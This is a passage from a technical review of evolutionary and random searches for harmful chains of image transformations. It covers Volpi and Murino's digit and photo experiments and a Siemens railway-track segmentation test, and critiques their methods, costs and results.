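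A chain's encoding includes its order, but the search explores order poorly, and no experiment isolates the effect of order. Volpi and Murino could have tested this effect by scoring the steps of the worst chain they found in every other order. A chain of three has at most 5 other orders and a chain of five at most 119, which is a small addition to a search of a thousand evaluations or more.

Mutation has a similar weakness with strengths. Contrast ×0.6 and the next strength up are just two of the 211 items, so when mutation replaces a contrast step, there is only a 9% chance that it keeps the contrast change and alters just its strength. A later black-box method, *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (2021), chooses transformations and their strengths separately. An outer evolutionary algorithm picks the sequence of image filters, and an inner one tunes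 their parameters, again with one chain for all images. The drawback is that each sequence needs its own inner search. Otte and colleagues' railway study uses differential evolution, another evolutionary algorithm.

### How much damage the searches found

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CamVid consists of street scenes filmed from a car. The table gives accuracy in percent under the worst chain that each method found:

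| Task | Steps | Original images | Random search | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 3 | 99.3 ± 0.1 | 16.0 ± 2.4 | 12.2 ± 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5 | 94.6 ± 0.0 | 72.4 ± 2.6 | 56.5 ± 14.9 |
| CamVid street scenes | 5 | 86.2 ± 0.7 | 45.8 ± 2.7 | 31.1 ± 1.3 |
| Face detector | 3 | 87.8 ± 0.7 | 78.9 ± 1.0 | 70.5 ± 6.9 |
| Face detector | 5 | 87.8 ± 0.7 | 51.6 ± 1.4 | 17.4 ± 13.4 |

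The ± figures show the spread across six trained models for MNIST, three each for CIFAR-10 and CamVid, and four sets of 1,000 photographs for the face detector.

The worst chains reduce the MNIST models' accuracy to near the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Turning the digits into plain negatives, a known weakness of such models, lowers accuracy only to 43.6%. Models trained with an earlier method by Volpi and other colleagues, which adds adversarial images, do little better against the worst chains, falling to 19.2% under random search and 17.7% under evolutionary search.

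The CamVid figures come from only 30 test images. These contain over five million pixels, but neighbouring pixels mostly share the same light and objects, so they are far from independent. The search also chose its chain on the same 30 images used to report accuracy, so the chain is likely to do somewhat less damage on other images. This difference is unlikely to explain much of the 55-point fall.

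Evolution found a more harmful chain than random search in every row. Whether it is the better method also depends on how many evaluations each was allowed. Volpi and Murino report the best of several evolutionary runs, so a fair count has to include all of them:

| Task | Random search | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10,000 | 6 × 1,000 = 6,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 3 × 1,010 = 3,030 |
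| CamVid street scenes | 500 | 3 × 510 = 1,530 |
| Face detector, at each length | 15,000 | 6 × 1,010 = 6,060 |

On CIFAR-10 and CamVid, each run of evolutionary search used almost exactly as many evaluations as random search, but the paper reports only the best of three runs. Evolution's lead of about 15 points may therefore come partly from the extra attempts. On CIFAR-10, the spread of its results is also nearly as large as its lead.

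On MNIST, evolutionary search beat random search by only 3.8 points, with spreads of 2.4 and 2.8, though it had a smaller budget. Its speed is better evidence of an advantage. Volpi and Murino set a threshold at the accuracy that only one in 1,000 random chains falls below. Evolutionary search got below it after about 310 evaluations, averaged over six runs. Random search needs 1,000 draws on average to do the same, and has a 27% chance of doing so within 310.

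The results on the face detector support evolution most strongly. With two-fifths as many evaluations as random search, evolution lowered accuracy by about twice as much at both chain lengths: 17.3 points against 8.9 with three steps, and 70.4 against 36.2 with five. This is probably because evolution can keep two or three harmful steps and improve the others, whereas random search draws a whole new chain each time.

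Luck still plays a large part. With five steps, evolution's results vary by 13.4 points between sets of faces even after taking the best of six runs, so a tester who makes only one run may do much worse. (Accuracy here is just the share of faces found. Every image contains a face, so false alarms do not count.)

In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) compared random search with a genetic algorithm on equal budgets. Each chain applied speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation in a fixed order, with each either off or at one of five strengths. That gives 6⁴ = 1,296 chains, few enough to score them all in advance. The researchers measured an altered image's resemblance to the original in two ways, and for each measure picked the 27 chains with the best trade-offs between damage and resemblance. They then measured how early each search method found these chains, on a scale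 where a random order scores about 0.5.

Random search scored 0.510 and 0.503 on the two measures, and the genetic algorithm scored 0.540 and 0.552. This lead is narrow, but the task differed from Volpi and Murino's. The genetic algorithm maximised a single score, the smaller of damage and resemblance, so its objective did not favour collecting all 27 trade-offs. Arif and colleagues also ran it with a population size and other settings that they had tuned for their own algorithm.

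### Training on the chains found

Volpi and Murino also used the search to train models that resist these transformations. Training begins with a pool that contains only the instruction to leave the image as it is. It then alternates between two stages:

1. Train the model for a while. For each image, draw a chain from the pool and apply it.
2. Search for the chain that does the current model the most damage on a sample of training images, and add it to the pool.

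After a set number of searches (100 for MNIST), training continues with the final pool. Each search is short, with 100 evaluations for random search and 110 for evolution. As a baseline, Volpi and Murino trained other models on chains drawn at random from the whole space, with no search.

The first three rows of the next table give accuracy under the worst chain that a new evolutionary search found for each kind of model. The other rows give accuracy on datasets whose images the models had never seen. All figures are percentages.

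| Test | Standard training | Random chains | Chains from random search | Chains from evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, worst chain | 12.2 | 92.7 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, worst chain | 56.5 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 91.3 |
| CamVid, worst chain | 31.1 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 36.5 | 39.5 | 47.4 | 48.9 |
| SYN (synthetic digits) | 47.7 | 60.3 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| MNIST-M (digits on photographs) | 59.0 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
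| USPS (scanned post) | 81.2 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) | 87.2 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 87.8 |
| STL (other photographs) | 46.6 | 50.3 | 52.6 | 53.4 |

Most of the protection comes from training on transformed images of any kind. On MNIST, training on random chains raises worst-case accuracy by 80 points, and searching for harmful chains adds another 5. On CamVid, the search adds about 1 point. Accuracy on the original images hardly changes for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and falls by about 1 point for CamVid.

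Training with random search or evolution, at about 100 evaluations each, produces models of similar quality. The largest gap between the two, 4.6 points on CIFAR-10, is smaller than the 5.0-point spread among the models trained with random search.

Evolutionary search also stops outperforming random search once the models are retrained. Against the CamVid models trained on chains found by evolutionary search, it lowers accuracy to 82.2% and random search lowers it to 82.0%, even though evolutionary search again has three times the budget. This may be because the retrained models have few severe weaknesses for a genetic algorithm to build on.

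The retrained models are evidence that most chains don't simply destroy the image. The worst of 10,000 random chains reduced the original MNIST models' accuracy to 16.0%, while models trained with random search kept 97.7% accuracy under their own worst of 10,000. Nearly all of these chains, including many that defeat the original models, must therefore leave enough of the digit for a network to read, though not necessarily for a person. There is no similar evidence for the face detector, which Volpi and Murino did not retrain. They observed that it tends to fail when features such as the nose are no longer visible, so the images may have lost the most detail in the experiment that best supports evolutionary search.

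On unseen datasets, training on chains found by evolutionary search instead of random chains adds 9.4 points on SVHN and 6.5 on MNIST-M, but 1.9 on SYN and 0.8 on USPS. The SVHN gain is uncertain because models trained on the evolved chains vary by 5.2 points there. USPS digits differ from MNIST digits mainly in shape, which colour transformations do not change.

The CIFAR-10 models also differed in how long they were trained. Volpi and Murino trained the standard models and those using random chains for 200 passes through the training images, but trained the search-trained models for at least 500, with five passes after each of 100 searches. The longer training may explain part of the gain of about 3 points on STL over random chains. The MNIST comparison does not have this problem, because every model was trained for a million weight updates.

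Other training methods have since done better on the four unseen digit sets. Heidari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, list an average of 68.5% for training with random search and 82.7% for their own method. Their models learn from five groups of three transformations, chosen by hand rather than by search, and some of the transformations rotate, stretch or partly cover the digit. The comparison is uneven because they train on 10,000 MNIST images and Volpi and Murino used 50,000, but the larger training set should have favoured the older method. Looking for harmful transformations is still competitive. AdvST, which adjusts ordinary image transformations adversarially during training, comes second in Heidari and colleagues' comparison with an average of 80.1%.

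## The railway track experiment: how the search works

Otte and colleagues searched a wider range of image degradations than Volpi and Murino's colour changes. These include rain, fog, snow, zoom and affine warps, and many can be applied at any strength up to a limit.

Their images come from RailSem19, a public collection of 8,500 colour photographs taken from the front of trains. The model under test is a U-net, a common type of network for labelling pixels. For every pixel, it outputs the probability that the pixel belongs to a railway track. Siemens Mobility, the company's rail business, supplied the model, which had already been through training on RailSem19. The experiment runs in three stages:

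1. Sort the photographs into 30 clusters of similar images.
2. Set a maximum for each perturbation parameter by testing that parameter alone.
3. In each cluster, search for the chain of six perturbations, out of twelve, that lowers the model's IoU the most.

### Grouping the images

The most harmful chain depends on the kind of image. Otte and colleagues give the example of night photographs, which are affected more than others by perturbations that reduce the contrast. A single search over all 8,500 images could miss a chain that is especially harmful to one kind. Suppose a chain lowers the IoU by 0.50 on 309 night images and by 0.05 on the rest. Its mean deterioration is 0.066, so a chain that lowers the IoU by 0.08 on every image would rank above it. The search could also run on one photograph at a time, but Otte and colleagues expect chains found on several images to be more meaningful.

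The grouping starts with EfficientNetB4, an existing image classifier, which turns each photograph into a list of about 1,700 numbers describing what is in it. UMAP, a method designed to keep similar images close together, then compresses each list to 10 numbers. It measures similarity with the cosine metric, which compares the direction of two lists and ignores their overall size. Finally, k-means places 30 centres among the images, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle.

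Otte and colleagues also tried two other clustering methods. Hierarchical clustering produced groups of very unequal size, and DBSCAN, which finds dense regions, dropped many images as outliers. Dropping outliers is unsuitable for a safety test because a model may well be weakest on unusual scenes. K-means assigns every image to a cluster, and the clusters range from fewer than 100 images to 631.

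The grouping needs no access to the U-net, so the method remains black-box. But the clusters reflect image similarity as measured by EfficientNetB4, which may have little to do with how the U-net fails. If the U-net performs poorly on wet rails and images of them are spread over ten clusters, no single search will concentrate on them.

### Scoring a chain

The U-net outputs probabilities, so its IoU depends on how high a probability must be for a pixel to count as track. Otte and colleagues compute the IoU at three thresholds and take the mean. For predicted probabilities p and a true mask y, the score is

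S(p, y) = [IoU(p > 0.5, y) + IoU(p > 0.9, y) + IoU(p > 0.99, y)] / 3

The 12-pixel track in the earlier example had an IoU of 0.57, which we'll assume was measured at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.9, the model marks 7 pixels, 6 of them correctly, so the IoU is 6/13, or 0.46. At 0.99, it marks 3 pixels, all correctly, so the IoU is 3/12, or 0.25. The score is the mean of the three IoUs, 0.43.

The score is averaged over thresholds because the model's probabilities may be miscalibrated. Of the pixels it rates at 0.9, for example, the share that are track may be well above or below 90%. But averaging makes the score depend on the model's confidence as well as on where it places the track. Suppose the model marks a track perfectly at probabilities above 0.99, and on a foggy copy of the image it marks exactly the same pixels at 0.8. The mask at 0.5 is still perfect, but the masks at 0.9 and 0.99 are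 now empty, so the score falls from 1 to 0.33. The search would count this as a deterioration of 0.67, although a train system using a threshold of 0.5 would receive the same mask as before. The loss of confidence may be a useful warning, but the mean deterioration alone doesn't show how much of the track the model has lost.

The optimiser maximises the mean deterioration over the N images of a cluster. With p′ for the prediction on the perturbed image, the paper prints it as

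e = (1/N) × sum over images of [S(p, y) − S(p′, y)]

This formula compares the prediction on the perturbed image with the original mask y. But in the paper's text, each chain returns a perturbed image and its own mask y′, which differs from y if the chain contains a geometric perturbation such as an affine warp. The second term should then be S(p′, y′). The difference is large for thin objects. If a warp shifts a straight, 10-pixel-wide track sideways by 5 pixels, a prediction that matches the shifted track exactly has an IoU of only 5/15, or 0.33, with the original mask.

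The printed formula is probably a notation error. Otte and colleagues chose an internal Siemens tool over public ones because it works directly with RailSem19's mask format, and a tool only needs to read the masks if it also changes them. But outsiders would need the tool to check whether it does change them.

The first term, S(p, y), doesn't depend on the chain, so the U-net needs to process the original images only once. For the same reason, maximising e is equivalent to minimising the mean score on the perturbed images. This is convenient because Nevergrad, the library that runs the search, minimises by default, according to Facebook Research's manual.

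### Limiting the strengths

Otte and colleagues limit every parameter in advance so that the search can't simply set the contrast to zero. They try a grid of values for one parameter at a time, apply each value to the whole dataset, and set the maximum to the value that lowers the mean IoU by about 1%. If blurs 3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels wide lowered it by 0.2%, 0.5%, 1.1% and 3%, the maximum would be 7 pixels. They also leave out perturbations that are too strong, such as histogram equalisation, which changes an image's brightness values so that each occurs about equally often.

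Setting the limits would take around 35 hours of computing. At 20 images per second, testing one parameter value on 8,500 images takes about 7 minutes, and the grid has ten values for each of 30 parameters.

The 1% limit applies to an average over the whole dataset, so a perturbation can stay within it and still affect some images much more. If a darkening lowers performance by 0.20 on each of 309 night images and by 0.003 on each of the others, the average drop is still only 0.01, and the search may use that darkening at full strength on the night images. Otte and colleagues seem to have run into this problem. In five of the 30 clusters, including the one with night scenes and tunnels, they disabled the brightness perturbation to avoid trivial counterexamples, which left eleven perturbations to choose from.

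The limit also applies to each parameter separately, so a perturbation with six parameters can have all six at their maximum. If a chain's six perturbations have 20 parameters in total and the effects simply add up, the mean IoU could fall by about 20% without breaking any limit. The search found falls of 0.08 to 0.65, depending on the cluster, so addition alone is unlikely to explain the largest.

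Because the limits come from the tested model's own errors, a fragile model is tested with weaker perturbations. If model A loses 1% at a blur of 5 pixels and model B at 11 pixels, the search can blur images more than twice as widely for B. This is reasonable for finding surprising combinations within one model, but the results can't be used to rank two models. Ranking them would require common limits, for example from measurements of real cameras.

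### Zoom and rain

The "zoom" perturbation selects a rectangle of the image. The tool originally placed the rectangle at random, so the same parameters could produce a close-up of the rails in one run and of the embankment in the next. Otte and colleagues added the rectangle's coordinates to the parameters, so the optimiser sets the position.

If the position is random, the optimiser cannot learn which positions are harmful, because it cannot choose the same one again. A search that keeps the highest-scoring chain may also keep a mediocre one that scored well because its rectangle happened to land in a harmful position. A tester who repeats that chain then measures a smaller deterioration.

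Otte and colleagues advise against any perturbation with strong random effects that no parameter controls. Weak random effects are less of a problem. Pixel noise, for example, is random, but a 1920 by 1080 photograph has about two million pixels, so two draws with the same standard deviation should affect the model in nearly the same way.

"Rain" has six parameters: opaqueness, size, density, blur, angle and speed. Some are whole numbers and others are decimals. A single strength setting could not distinguish a fine, dense drizzle from a few thick streaks, which may hide the rails in different ways. Five values for each parameter give 15,625 kinds of rain, while a severity grid has five. The optimiser might find, for instance, an angle at which the model classifies the streaks as rails. The rule for setting limits suits some parameters better than others, because increasing the density makes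 the rain stronger, while a steeper angle only makes it different.

### Writing a chain as a list of numbers

The optimiser works on a vector θ, a single list of numbers that contains the choice of six perturbations, their order and all their parameters. Otte and colleagues do not say how θ represents the order. This matters because their optimiser creates new candidates by adding and subtracting old ones, and it cannot subtract blur from fog until the choice of perturbation is expressed in numbers.

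The Nevergrad library converts each variable to real numbers on a standard scale, where the starting values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (Rapin, Bennet and colleagues, 2020, *Open Source Evolutionary Structured Optimization*). A choice between three labels becomes three weights, one for each label.

A tester could therefore describe a chain with six choices, one for each position, and twelve weights for each choice, for a total of 72 numbers before any parameters. This encoding would allow blur to appear in two positions, which Otte and colleagues' method forbids, so the tester would need an extra rule for repeats. In Rapin and colleagues' example, the library samples the label after changing the weights, so the same weights can produce different chains. This sampling would bring back the kind of randomness that Otte and colleagues removed from zoom.

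A standard alternative is to give each perturbation a number, called a key, sort the perturbations by key, and take the top six in order. This needs only twelve keys, no perturbation can appear twice, and any list of keys without ties gives a valid chain. If the starting keys are drawn independently from the same distribution, all 665,280 possible chains are equally likely.

Sorting also has drawbacks. Most small changes to the keys don't alter the order, so the score stays the same until two keys swap places, and then it may jump. The vector must also hold parameters for all twelve perturbations, though those of the six unused ones don't affect the score. If fog enters the chain late in the search, the search may never have tested its current strength with the other perturbations in the chain.

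For orderings, Nevergrad's manual also links to examples with the travelling-salesman problem, where the solution is the order in which to visit a set of cities.

### Differential evolution

Otte and colleagues use Nevergrad's two-point differential evolution with a budget of 5,000 for each cluster. Differential evolution keeps a population of vectors and tries to improve each of them in turn:

1. Take one member of the population as the parent and build a mutant by adding differences between members to it.
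2. Build a child by combining the parent with the mutant.
3. Decode the child into a chain and measure its mean deterioration.
4. Let the child replace the parent if it does more damage. Otherwise discard it.

The differences determine how far the search moves. The documentation of optimagic, a Python library that gives access to Nevergrad's optimisers, lists two weights for them, F1 and F2, both 0.8 by default. Two weights fit a common version of the method known as current-to-best, which picks two other members A and B at random:

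mutant = parent + F1 × (A − B) + F2 × (best − parent)

"Best" is the best member so far. The F2 term moves the parent towards it, and the F1 term adds a step whose size depends on how much the members differ. These steps are large while the population is spread out and shrink as it converges, according to *Differential Evolution*, a page in the manual of another Python library, Gradient-Free-Optimizers. If the blur strengths in the population range from 0 to 1, the F1 term can change the strength by up to 0.8. Once they all lie between 0.8 and 0.9, it can change it by at most 0.08. The search therefore moves from trying very different chains to making fine adjustments without a preset schedule.

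In ordinary differential evolution, the child takes each number at random from either the parent or the mutant. Two-point crossover cuts the vector in two places and takes the block between the cuts from one and the rest from the other, so neighbouring numbers are more likely to stay together. Suppose θ has 40 numbers and the six for rain are neighbours. If each number is equally likely to come from the parent or the mutant, all six come from the same one only 3% of the time. With two random cuts, they stay together 76% of the time, because both cuts must miss the five gaps between them. A combination of size, density and angle that works well is therefore more likely to survive.

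Rapin and colleagues compared the two kinds of crossover on the design of an optical mirror with 40 layers, each described by two numbers. Ordinary differential evolution did far worse than the versions that copy blocks, but the best choice of block was hard to predict. A crossover that always kept a layer's two numbers together nearly halved the remaining error of another evolutionary method, yet it more than quadrupled the error of differential evolution compared with plain two-point crossover. The layout of θ, which Otte and colleagues do not describe, may therefore affect how well the railway search works.

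In Volpi and Murino's genetic algorithm, the ten children replace the whole population even if they do less damage. Replacement is stricter here, so a member's score never gets worse. This search also addresses other weaknesses of that algorithm by letting strengths change by small amounts and by using sorting keys, which let a perturbation move to another position in the chain without having to draw the exact change by chance.

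### One update by hand

The following made-up example has four perturbations and a chain of two. Each vector holds four keys and then four strengths, where 0 is no effect and 1 is the maximum. The two perturbations with the highest keys form the chain, starting with the highest.

| | Blur key | Noise key | Rain key | Fog key | Blur strength | Noise strength | Rain strength | Fog strength | Chain |
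|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | blur, rain |
| Best | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | blur, noise |
| A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | noise, rain |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | fog, blur |
| Mutant | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.14 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.0 | 0.62 | noise, blur |
| Child | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.14 | 0.82 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | noise, blur |

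The mutant's noise key, for example, is 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.4) + 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 1.0. The fog key is negative, which is fine because only the ranking of the keys matters. But the search would have to bring a strength above 1 back within its limit.

The cuts fall after the first and fifth numbers, so the child takes the second to fifth numbers from the mutant and the rest from the parent. The parent blurs the image at strength 0.5 and then adds rain at 0.4. After this single update, the child adds noise at 0.3 and then blurs at 0.82.

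Suppose the parent lowers the mean IoU by 0.12. The child replaces the parent if it lowers the mean IoU by 0.15, but not if it lowers it by only 0.10. The smaller drop seems quite possible here because the child blurs the image after adding noise, which removes much of the noise. With a noise key of 0.85 instead of 1.0, the child would have blurred first, and the noise would have kept its full strength.

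In this example, the child keeps the parent's noise strength of 0.3 because the mutant's value of 0.86 lay just outside the block. The value of 0.3 had not affected the parent's score, since the parent's chain had no noise.

### What the search costs

Otte and colleagues write that a cluster of 300 images takes about 20 hours on a GPU. This matches 5,000 evaluations at 15 seconds each, which take 75,000 seconds, or 20.8 hours. They give the budget as 5,000 "iterations", which could mean 5,000 rounds for the whole population, but the reported time fits only if each iteration is one evaluation.

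Searching all 8,500 images takes 5,000 × 8,500 / 20 = 2,125,000 seconds, or about 590 GPU-hours. Clustering does not change this total, since each image goes through the model 5,000 times either way. But it lets a tester run the 30 searches on separate GPUs, in which case the search on the largest cluster, with 631 images, would finish last, after about 44 hours.

Even with only five strengths per perturbation, there are 10.4 billion possible chains, and testing 5,000 of them covers only about one in two million. With a population of 30, each member would get around 165 chances to improve.

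### Would another optimiser do better?

Nevergrad's manual recommends two-point differential evolution as excellent in many cases, including when many evaluations run in parallel, though Facebook Research calls its own rules of thumb questionable. For mixtures of discrete and continuous variables where high precision does not matter, the manual recommends a different optimiser, PortfolioDiscreteOnePlusOne. A perturbation chain fits that description, because it hardly matters whether a harmful blur has strength 0.82 or 0.83.

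The choice also depends on how the vector encodes the order. *Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization with Order-Invariant Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that some of Nevergrad's methods, such as particle swarms and CMA-ES, target continuous problems and are unlikely to compete on discrete ones. It lists versions of differential evolution among the library's discrete methods, but doesn't name the two-point version.

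The most recent comparison on image models is Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They tested seven optimisers that use only a classifier's output probabilities to search for numbers that, when added separately to every colour value in a single image, make the classifier mislabel it. Four are the classic version of differential evolution and three variants (JADE, SADE and SHADE) that adjust their own settings during the search. The others are a genetic algorithm, the Grey Wolf Optimizer (GWO) and INFO, which uses weighted means of vectors.

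In some runs the objective also included a penalty for large changes. The table gives the share of images that each optimiser got the classifier to mislabel, in percent, when it could shift colour values by up to a fifth of their range:

| Optimiser | CIFAR-10, no penalty | CIFAR-10, small penalty | ImageNet, no penalty | ImageNet, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic differential evolution | 59.7 | 74.0 | 100 | 100 |
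| JADE | 54.5 | 81.8 | 90 | 100 |
| SADE | 55.8 | 66.2 | 90 | 100 |
| SHADE | 55.8 | 89.6 | 90 | 95 |
| Genetic algorithm | 57.1 | 97.4 | 85 | 100 |
| GWO | 10.4 | 62.3 | 15 | 100 |
| INFO | 53.3 | 53.3 | 85 | 85 |

Zarzecki and Arabas prefer the genetic algorithm and SHADE, which combine high success rates with small changes to the image. The railway search doesn't need to keep its changes small as long as they stay within the limits, so the columns without a penalty are the closer match. Classic differential evolution leads in those columns. It also pushed the classifier's probability for the correct class lower than any other method did.

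The evidence for this lead is weak, however. All the percentages are multiples of 1/77 for CIFAR-10 and 1/20 for ImageNet, which suggests that they were calculated from 77 and 20 images. If so, the gap between 100% and 85% on ImageNet is only three images. Without the penalty, nearly all successes came at the first attempt that the study counted, so the success rates in those columns may be due more to the random starting noise than to the search.

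The problem is also very different from the railway search. The search can change 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 in an ImageNet image, while a chain has perhaps a few dozen parameters. A chain also involves choosing an order and discrete options, which colour values do not. Zarzecki and Arabas used a population of 500 for up to 500 rounds, or 250,000 evaluations for one image. With that population, Otte and colleagues' 5,000 evaluations would allow only ten rounds. The seven methods did not include two-point differential evolution, and all of them ran with the default settings of another library, mealpy.

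Zarzecki and Arabas found that a simple local search, run on the same image from different random seeds, often ended in different solutions of varying quality. This finding may carry over more easily to chains of perturbations. If it does, a second search on the same railway cluster could return a different chain, perhaps one that harms the model's performance more.

The direct way to choose an optimiser would be to compare several on the railway images. Running two-point differential evolution, PortfolioDiscreteOnePlusOne and random search on one cluster of 300 images would take about 63 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of the GPU time for the full experiment.

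## The railway track experiment: what it found and what it leaves unproved

The Siemens experiment used RailSem19, a dataset released in 2019. Its 8,500 photographs come from 530 video sequences, according to *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026). *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (2026) reports that they show railways and tram lines in 38 countries. Each photograph has a mask that assigns its pixels to about 20 classes, such as rail track, tram track, vegetation and sky.

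*RailSafeNet* (2025), a paper on tram safety, points out that a segmentation model from 2019 generated these masks. The dataset's creators put the IoU of most labels well above 90%, so the masks are good but not perfect. If a mask adds a stray strip of 10 pixels to a 90-pixel track, a prediction that marks exactly the real track scores 90/100, or 0.90, and one that marks half of it scores 0.45. The measured fall is then 0.45, whereas it would be 0.50 with a correct mask. Errors of this size don't change the overall finding.

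Otte and colleagues don't say whether tram tracks count as tracks for their U-net. This matters most for city streets, one of the clusters where the model did badly. According to *RailSafeNet*, the rail-track class occurs in about 7,800 of the images, which leaves about 700 without it. Many of those probably show tram tracks, which have their own class.

The U-net was trained on RailSem19 too, and the paper mentions no separate test images. Models usually do better on their training images than on new ones, and they may lose some of that advantage when an image is altered. For example, the U-net might score 0.90 on a training photograph but 0.80 on a similar new one. If a chain lowers both scores to 0.50, the experiment records a deterioration of 0.40 instead of 0.30. The experiment could also understate the deterioration if the network has memorised a training scene so well that it still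 recognises it through blur and rain.

### Damage by type of scene

The mean deterioration per cluster ranges from 0.08 to 0.65, with a median of 0.165. It exceeds 0.4 in five of the 30 clusters, which together hold 16% of the photographs:

| Cluster | Images | Deterioration | Brightness perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night scenes and tunnels | 309 | 0.65 | disabled |
| Brown soil, wiper visible | 92 | 0.46 | disabled |
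| Snow, wiper visible | 97 | 0.44 | allowed |
| City streets | 631 | 0.42 | allowed |
| Window with wiper | 210 | 0.42 | disabled |

The three clusters at 0.08 show yellow fields, grass with a wiper, and rails on gravel among trees.

On the night photographs, the U-net's mean IoU must have started at 0.65 or higher, since it can't fall below zero, and ended at 0.35 or lower. The paper doesn't list the original score for each cluster, so it is hard to be more precise. The missing scores also make the ranking harder to interpret, because a fall of 0.42 is less than half of an original score of 0.90 but 70% of a score of 0.60. A cluster in which the model starts at 0.30 could never show a deterioration above 0.30, however easily the model fails there.

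Otte and colleagues conclude that the model is less robust on dark images, images with wipers and complex urban scenes. The evidence on wipers is mixed. Average deterioration is 0.30 in the six clusters with a wiper in view and 0.20 in the other 24. But where similar scenery appears both with and without a wiper, the difference is large only for snow (0.44 with a wiper, 0.22 without). Deterioration is slightly higher with a wiper for suburbs (0.16 with, 0.14 without) and slightly lower for grass (0.08 with, 0.11 without). The wiper itself may matter less than what often comes with it, such as a wet windscreen or poor light.

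All five clusters in which the researchers disabled the brightness perturbation are among the eight worst. If anything, disabling it makes the figures for these clusters too low, because the worst chain from eleven perturbations can't do more damage than the worst chain from twelve. The researchers disabled it to avoid trivial counterexamples, but the paper gives no rule for recognising one, and other perturbations that reduce contrast, such as fog, were still available on the night photographs.

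### The chains it found

For snow with a wiper, the search returned blur, noise, affine warp, zoom, rain and padding, in that order. Blurring before adding noise leaves the noise at full strength, and drawing the rain after the zoom keeps the streaks at their normal size. This result doesn't establish whether a train's camera could produce such a picture.

Blur appears in all 30 chains and always near the start. Snow tends to come late. Fog appears in only three chains, also near the start.

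If the searches had picked their perturbations at random, blur and fog would each have appeared in about 15 of the 30 chains. The chance of blur appearing in all 30 would have been about one in 700 million. So the searches almost certainly responded to the scores, unless the encoding somehow favours blur, for example because of its place in a list. A tester could check this by shuffling the list and searching again.

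The limits allow each parameter to do about the same average damage on its own. Blur's frequent appearance therefore suggests that it does more harm when combined with other perturbations, although a perturbation with several parameters is allowed that much damage for each one. Fog's rarity doesn't show that the U-net performs well in fog, because the limit may have permitted only thin fog.

Otte and colleagues suggest that snow probably comes late so that later perturbations don't weaken it, but they report no test of this. The explanation is plausible for blur. A 3×3 mean blur turns a flake one pixel wide and 180 grey levels brighter than its background into a patch of nine pixels that are only 20 levels brighter. But blur is always near the start, so snow would usually come after it even in the third position. The explanation can account for snow coming later than that only if other perturbations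 weaken it too. A simple test would be to take a chain that contains snow, move the snow through all six positions while leaving everything else as it is, and score each version. With 300 images this takes a minute and a half.

The paper does not explain why fog comes early, but a similar calculation may. Suppose the rails differ from the gravel by 60 grey levels, and fog halves every difference in the image. If noise with a standard deviation of 30 comes after the fog, the rails differ from the gravel by 30 and the noise is also 30. If the noise comes first, the fog halves it too, to 15, so the rails stand out twice as clearly. Three chains are too few to tell whether this explains fog's position.

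### Does the search go beyond grids and pairwise suites?

Otte and colleagues say that their approach goes "beyond existing grid-based or combinatorial testing". It does try chains that those methods leave out, since a severity grid has no chains of six and a pairwise suite contains only a tiny share of them. But the experiment can't show that a grid or a pairwise suite would have missed the weaknesses that the search found, because the paper reports results from neither.

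A grid might have found several of these clusters. Each parameter is limited to an average fall of about 0.01 over 8,500 images, or 85 in total. If all of that fall came from the 309 night photographs, each would lose 0.28 (85/309) from one parameter at its limit. The same calculation gives 0.40 for the cluster of windows with wipers, nearly as much as the fall from the whole chain there, and more than 0.85 for the snow and brown-soil clusters with wipers, about twice the fall from the whole chain. These are extreme cases, since some of the fall surely comes from other images, but the limits don't rule out that a single perturbation caused most of the fall in those clusters.

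The city street cluster is better evidence that combinations of perturbations matter. It has 631 images, so one parameter can lower its mean IoU by at most 0.13 if no other image improves. Reaching 0.42 by adding separate effects would take at least four parameters at their limits, and each would have to harm almost only city street images. An interaction between perturbations seems more likely.

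The researchers may already have had the data to settle the matter. To set the limits, they scored the whole dataset under each parameter value separately. If they kept each image's score, they could average the scores by cluster to get a severity grid for every kind of scene without running the model again.

A pairwise suite would also have been much faster than the search, which took 20 hours. Covering every pair at five strengths and in both orders takes at least 220 chains of six perturbations, or about an hour for 300 images. Since these chains are as long as the worst one the search found, one of them might have come close to it.

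The paper has no comparison with random search either, so it doesn't show how much differential evolution contributed. On average, only one chain in 5,001 does more damage than the best of 5,000 random ones. In Volpi and Murino's experiments, evolutionary search beat random search by 4 to 34 points of accuracy, but the margin in the railway experiment could fall outside that range.

The paper gives one result for each cluster, with no repeated runs. The closest thing to a repeat is a pair of clusters that both show suburbs, and the model's performance drops by 0.14 on each. Two other clusters show trains or railcars, and performance drops by 0.15 and 0.17 on those. These similar results are encouraging, but all four clusters are easy, and luck may play a larger part where performance can drop further.

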